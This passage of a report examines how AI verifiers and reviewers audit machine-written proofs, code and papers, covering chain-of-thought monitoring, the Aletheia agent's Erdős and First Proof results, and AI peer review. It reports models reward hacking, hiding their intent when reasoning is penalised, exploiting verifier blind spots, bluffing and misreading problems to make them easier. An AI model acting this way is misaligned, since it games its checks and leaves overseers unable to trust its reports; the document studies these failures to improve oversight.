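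If a verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, adding more readings won't correct the automatic labels, and the next verifier will learn that proofs with that flaw are sound. Starting each model from the other may also give them similar weaknesses, as the earlier findings on self-review suggest.

The system still did well on competition problems. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human grading makes these results credible, and they would be hard to explain if the generator had mainly learned to fool its verifier. But they came from a search that kept up to 64 candidate proofs per problem and revised them over up to 16 rounds, so they don't show how much the training alone contributed.

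Shao and colleagues also report that single attempts by their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. That comparison deserves less weight because their own verifier did the scoring, and only their model had been trained to satisfy it.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the auditor instead. They rewarded their plan-and-check verifier, AgentV-RL, with 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. They skipped any group of attempts that all received the same reward, because the verifier learns from differences within a group. The labels were based on known answers, which gave the verifier an external standard that DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds lacked, although a badly argued solution can still match the known answer. They used the verifier to select and revise solutions but didn't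 train a generator on its verdicts, so they didn't test whether such a generator would learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

### When grading spoils the reasoning

A chain of thought can also reveal what a model is trying to do. For example, a model might write that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program. This is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning during training. GPT-4o caught reward hacking much better than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

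OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models whenever their reasoning contained a plan to misbehave did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent.

Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is safer because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and endorse. Their argument concerns something different from this finding, although the two seem to conflict. An attentive auditor can find a false step in a proof because the step is still false however the model words it. A plan to cheat appears in the text only if the model writes it down, so the model can avoid the penalty by leaving it out. Grading the correctness of steps is therefore less likely to teach a model to hide what is being graded, though a generator could still learn to write fewer or vaguer steps that give the auditor less to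 object to.

One compromise is to grade only the text the model submits. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward covers the finished proof and the self-assessment, but not the reasoning before them. The developer can then use that reasoning for monitoring. Grading the submitted text may still affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both and habits learned in one could carry over to the other.

OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring.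 They also recommend penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, which a grader can still do by looking at the model's actions.

Keeping reasoning away from the reward takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic disclosed the error in a risk report on Claude Mythos, and it had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Because of this exposure, reasoning from those models that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour, though the exposure doesn't prove that their reasoning became less informative.

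Training on an auditor's verdicts carries risks whether or not the reasoning is rewarded. Unrewarded reasoning can shrink until there is little to check. Rewarding it can improve it, but can also fill it with whatever the grader scores highly. Grading the finished argument seems better for mathematics and code, where people can check the submitted work directly. The case for leaving the reasoning ungraded is much stronger when the auditor is looking for signs of deception.

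### What to measure during training

The training auditor's approval rate can't show whether training is working, because training would raise it either way. The developer also needs a held-out auditor, which never supplies rewards, and experts who check a sample of the work. Suppose the three give these results, which are invented:

| Stage of training | Approved by training auditor | Approved by held-out auditor | Judged right by experts |
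|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| Middle | 65% | 60% | 57% |
| End | 90% | 62% | 55% |

The generator improves at the task up to the middle version, but after that it mostly improves at satisfying the training auditor. The developer should go back to the middle version and have experts label solutions that the training auditor approves and the held-out auditor rejects, because many of these will show what the training auditor has started to miss.

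The held-out auditor should come from a different model family. Models from different companies still share many errors, so it should also use calculations, code or sources where it can. A developer who keeps choosing the version the auditor rates highest is indirectly training on its verdicts. This makes the auditor less reliable over time, so the developer should replace it occasionally.

Experts should also review some solutions that both auditors approved, because only this will expose errors that both auditors miss. Even a small sample can be useful. Fatal errors in 10 of 50 approved solutions would rule out a claim that nearly all approved solutions are right. The tests on known errors also need to be repeated with errors from the newly trained generator.

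For the reasoning itself, the developer can track monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says the company measures it during training and before deployment. If monitorability falls between two versions of a model, that is a reason to check whether a grader has been reading the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that researchers worry changes in training methods, data or scale could also reduce it. OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can report the same measures, though some of its tests rely on data it can't share.

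Outsiders can check the rewards used in training as well as the results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, the AI safety group Apollo Research, will examine training data and successive versions of models to test the claim that training did not encourage the models to subvert safeguards. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

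## What audits have found in real mathematics, software and research

Real research has no answer key, so people learn how well an audit worked only when experts read what it approved. Mathematicians have done this for several collections of AI-written proofs, including some for problems that had been listed as unsolved.

### How Aletheia writes and checks a proof

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model:

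1. The Generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical English.
2. The Verifier reads the solution and looks for flaws.
3. The Reviser repairs a solution that needs only minor fixes and returns it to the Verifier.

In Google DeepMind's (2026) flowchart of Aletheia, a solution becomes the final output only if the Verifier marks it correct. If no solution passes within a set number of attempts, Aletheia returns none.

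The researchers found that a model could spot flaws it had missed while writing a solution if it checked the finished solution separately from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Song found little benefit from a fresh session in an experiment with planted errors, so the gain may depend on the task or on other parts of Aletheia's design.

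On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any level of computing power tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but more than 82% of its answers were right. Feng and colleagues expect many mathematicians to accept fewer answers in return for fewer errors, because mathematicians have little time to check them.

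Aletheia also uses Google Search. Training the model to search greatly reduced citations to papers that don't exist, but subtler errors remained. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors that the paper doesn't contain. Running Python code made little difference to calculation errors, probably because Gemini already made few of them.

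### What experts found in its approved answers

In December 2025, the researchers gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the answers:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 |
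| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |

Mathematicians rejected 68.5% of the answers they could mark, and only 6.5% of those answers solved the intended problem. Some rejections are less certain than others because most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant field and worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the specialists.

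Most of the approved answers were wrong partly because Aletheia could solve so few of the problems. If we leave out the 12 ambiguous answers and assume that Aletheia had no right answer to the 488 problems for which it returned nothing, there were 625 problems it couldn't solve, and it returned flawed answers to 137 of them, or 22%. If it had solved half of the 700 problems and made errors at the same rate on the rest, it would have returned 350 right answers and 77 flawed ones, so 82% of its answers would have been right. The team had too few experts to grade outputs for all 700 problems, so the study doesn't show how many right answers the Verifier rejected.

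In the 50 valid answers to the wrong question, Aletheia often chose another accepted meaning of a technical term because it had not received the definitions on the database's website. Other problem statements contained copying errors. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording was flawed. The researchers also found that Aletheia tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer.

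Machine-checked proofs can also fail to answer the intended question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems connected with four Erdős problems and left no gaps in the proofs. Someone still has to judge whether those theorems answer what Erdős meant to ask.

Checking whether the answers were new took longer than checking whether they were right. The team counted nine new solutions at one stage, five in its January 2026 paper, and four in the later paper on Aletheia. The answer to problem 1089 was already in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

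The researchers later gave Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computing power. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers didn't test Deep Think on any problems that Aletheia had missed.

### Two runs of the same system

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set problems that they have solved in their own research but not yet published. When it released its first ten problems in February 2026, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. Both runs answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Experts then judged the answers:

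| Problem | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Aletheia's headline score of six out of six counts the better of its two answers to each problem. But each run on its own included one or two wrong answers that the Verifier had approved. Across both runs, nine of the 12 approved answers were right. That is much better than the result on the Erdős problems, but the base models were newer and every First Proof problem was known to have a short proof.

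OpenAI also tried these problems and thought six of its answers were highly likely to be correct. Experts soon found a flaw in one, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the other five. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, ChatGPT helped verify the answers, and people chose the best of several attempts at some problems, so the result doesn't show how well the models would have done without that selection.

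### Research proofs under blind review

First Proof ran its second test itself, giving four AI systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems without help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, meaning software that calls public models and organises their work. The organisers gave the 39 solutions random animal names, and two or three specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it.

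The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they were unsure whether a gap was minor or major, they called it minor if another mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. An auditor could use the same test to decide whether to send an answer back for a small repair or review it again from the beginning.

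At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, at least one system produced a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining one. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven problems basically right. One solution impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human proof.

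The referees repeatedly complained that solutions handled routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Other solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed results. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording and even labels from the author's earlier paper without citing it. The harnesses had tried to check citations, but checking the papers a solution cites can't reveal a paper it should have cited.

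Barkallah and colleagues used these referee reports to test their method of rewriting proofs as blocks. They kept only proofs that every referee had called essentially flawless or every referee had said needed major revisions. They also left out one system's proofs because each contained many errors. The method found 66% of the errors, but it was tested on fairly clear-cut cases and could do worse on proofs that divide experts.

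Five systems took part in the third test, which First Proof published in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results:

| System | Problems correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five not submitted |
| Humanize, using an open model | 0 |

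Solutions could score from −1 to 1, and a problem that a system declined to answer scored zero. Under such a rule it can pay to hold back a doubtful proof. For example, if a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof with probability p of being right has this expected score:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Submitting is better than declining only when p is above 50%. Siege held back half of its answers, yet only three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. The second and third tests used different problems and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the systems improved.

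### False premises that sound like background knowledge

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, looked more closely at how such proofs go wrong. They read the reports that mathematicians had written on failed attempts at First Proof's first ten problems, and identified four patterns:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented citation | The proof relied on lemmas that didn't exist and credited them to real mathematicians |
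| Unsupported premise | The proof introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result" |
| Changed problem | The proof replaced the polynomials in the question with a related, better-known family |
| Steps that don't fit together | The proof smoothed a surface near each corner but never checked that the local changes were compatible where they overlapped |

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than those First Proof had tested, write eight proofs for three of the problems. All eight were wrong, and they found an unsupported premise in each one. They could not confirm that any citation was invented.

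In one problem, the model had to determine whether two probability distributions from physics were equivalent in a technical sense, and the correct answer was no. The model wrote that the first distribution was equivalent to a simpler one and called this a fundamental result, but it is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The model then reasoned correctly from that claim to the wrong answer. A citation check could not have exposed the error because the model cited nothing for the claim.

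To find such premises, the researchers wrote a program that searches for phrases like "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". A language model then reads each sentence in context and decides whether the proof depends on a substantial claim with no proof or citation. The model flagged five sentences, and all five were real faults. Five flags are too few to measure precision well, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 50%. The test also included no sound proofs, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

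The method caught an unsupported premise in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula where it didn't apply, without any of the telltale phrases. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that comparing each named theorem's conditions with the problem would have caught three of these four. Barkallah and colleagues' block-by-block checks include this kind of comparison.

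The sample is very small, and only one person judged which premises were unsupported. In their reports on stronger models, the mathematicians did describe invented citations, so which of the two faults is more common may depend on the model or the problem. Still, the referees in the second First Proof test made similar complaints about unexplained "standard arguments", which suggests that unsupported premises are not limited to small models.

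### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics than referees could quickly review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an internal model produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

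OpenAI also released Lean proofs, which covered about 42% of the main results by late November, according to the project's own records as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians still have to compare the formal statements with the manuscripts' claims. For the remaining results, readers have to rely on OpenAI's other checks or their own reading. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

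Corrections began within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others that relied on it. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, conditions and citations.

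Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts, citing *Scientific American*. If OpenAI's account is right, its checks could find such errors but did not finish until after the papers were released. If outside experts found the error first, OpenAI relied on readers to do part of the audit.

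The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. This is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had carefully read all the others in a day. Experts could get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the results without Lean proofs, which would be more representative than a selection of only famous problems. If they found serious errors in five of 50, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 21%.

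Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. If OpenAI also published the rejected attempts, an auditor could see how many claimed proofs failed its checks and whether any of those were right.

Some manuscripts are also hard to audit because the writing is hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Without a specific error to check, this label is weak evidence against the proof. Infobae reports a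 more positive view from the mathematician Hector Pasten, who thought the papers he looked at cited other researchers better.

### Software errors in the audit and in research code

An audit can also record the wrong verdict because of a fault in its own software. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and three others, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, verify them. In one round, the first model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem. Gemini and GPT rejected the proof after reading it, but the call to Claude failed with a technical error. The software stored this failure as a rejection, so the record showed three rejections although only two verifiers had judged the proof.

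Counting a failed call as a rejection sensibly prevents the system from accepting an unchecked proof, but it can also discard good proofs. If approval requires all three verifiers and each call fails independently 5% of the time, the system will reject 14% of sound proofs even if the verifiers never misjudge one. These false rejections would also distort any estimate of how often the verifiers agree. Recording failed calls separately and retrying them avoids both problems.

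The code researchers write for their experiments can be easier to audit than a proof, because a reviewer can run it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave three AI reviewers access to the files behind 82 scientific papers, including source code for 74% of them. The reviewers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

One of the papers presented a method for simulating molecules that repeatedly solves a matrix equation. An AI reviewer noticed that the program never checked whether the matrix was close to singular, which can make the solver fail. This was likely to matter because the matrix grows as the simulation adds molecular shapes, and similar shapes bring it closer to singular. The reviewer quoted the relevant line of code and the solver's documentation, and reported that the code crashed on a singular matrix.

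Anyone can repeat that test. It shows that the program can fail on some inputs, but not that it failed in any of the paper's simulations. A human reviewer of the same paper asked for a comparison with another simulation method and for advice on which calculations to use with the new method. Those comments were about scientific choices that testing the code could not settle.

### AI and human reviews of scientific papers

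To compare AI and human reviewers, Kim and colleagues split the reviews of all 82 papers into single criticisms. The papers came from *Nature* and related journals and covered physical, biological and health sciences. The AI reviewers read the versions that the authors had written before peer review. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. They asked up to three questions:

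1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, does it concern something significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence?

On a score combining all three, GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from those reviewers. The comparison is demanding because it uses only the best of up to three human reviewers per paper.

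The format may have favoured the AI reviewers, though. The researchers told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8 and had as many as 72. Reviewers who list every small problem will usually have a lower average score than those who report only the most important ones. The AI reviewers also attached quotations and explanations to each criticism, which would help them on the third question.

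The combined score also does not show that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top human, though their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. An author who can check each point might therefore find the GPT-5.2 review more useful, while an editor who acts on criticisms without checking them might do better with the human one.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the models' reviews that the human reviewers didn't share. Three caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models misinterpreted a specialised field's usual methods, lost track of information across long papers and extra files, or treated minor issues as serious. These are mistakes of context and judgement, so a calculator would catch few of them.

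Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human reviewers. Reviews overlapped in 21.0% of comparisons between AI reviewers, but in only 3.1% of those between human reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms made by one human reviewer, and another human raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were not similar to any human criticism.

An editor who already has three human reviews could therefore learn something new from one AI review, but would probably learn less from a second. If three AI reviewers each made the average number of criticisms, the authors would receive about 13 in total, including some repeats. Rating them all at the scientists' average pace would take two hours.

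The researchers also built a public reviewing tool from the script they used in this study. They report that 95.5% of its criticisms are correct, significant and well supported, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two existing services. GPT-5.2 scored only 60.0% with the scientists, a gap so large that the two figures were probably measured differently. The 95.5% is therefore not reliable evidence that almost every criticism from the new tool will hold up under expert review.

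Human reviewers disagree about papers too, so matching a human decision is a poor test of an AI reviewer. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Such disagreements are often about whether a result is important enough or whether the paper should have included another comparison. An auditor shouldn't count these points as errors just because a critic objects to them. It is more useful to list them separately, with the reasons on each side, and let an editor or another expert decide. Conferences already need a way to do this for thousands of papers, since AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track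 of its 2026 meeting.
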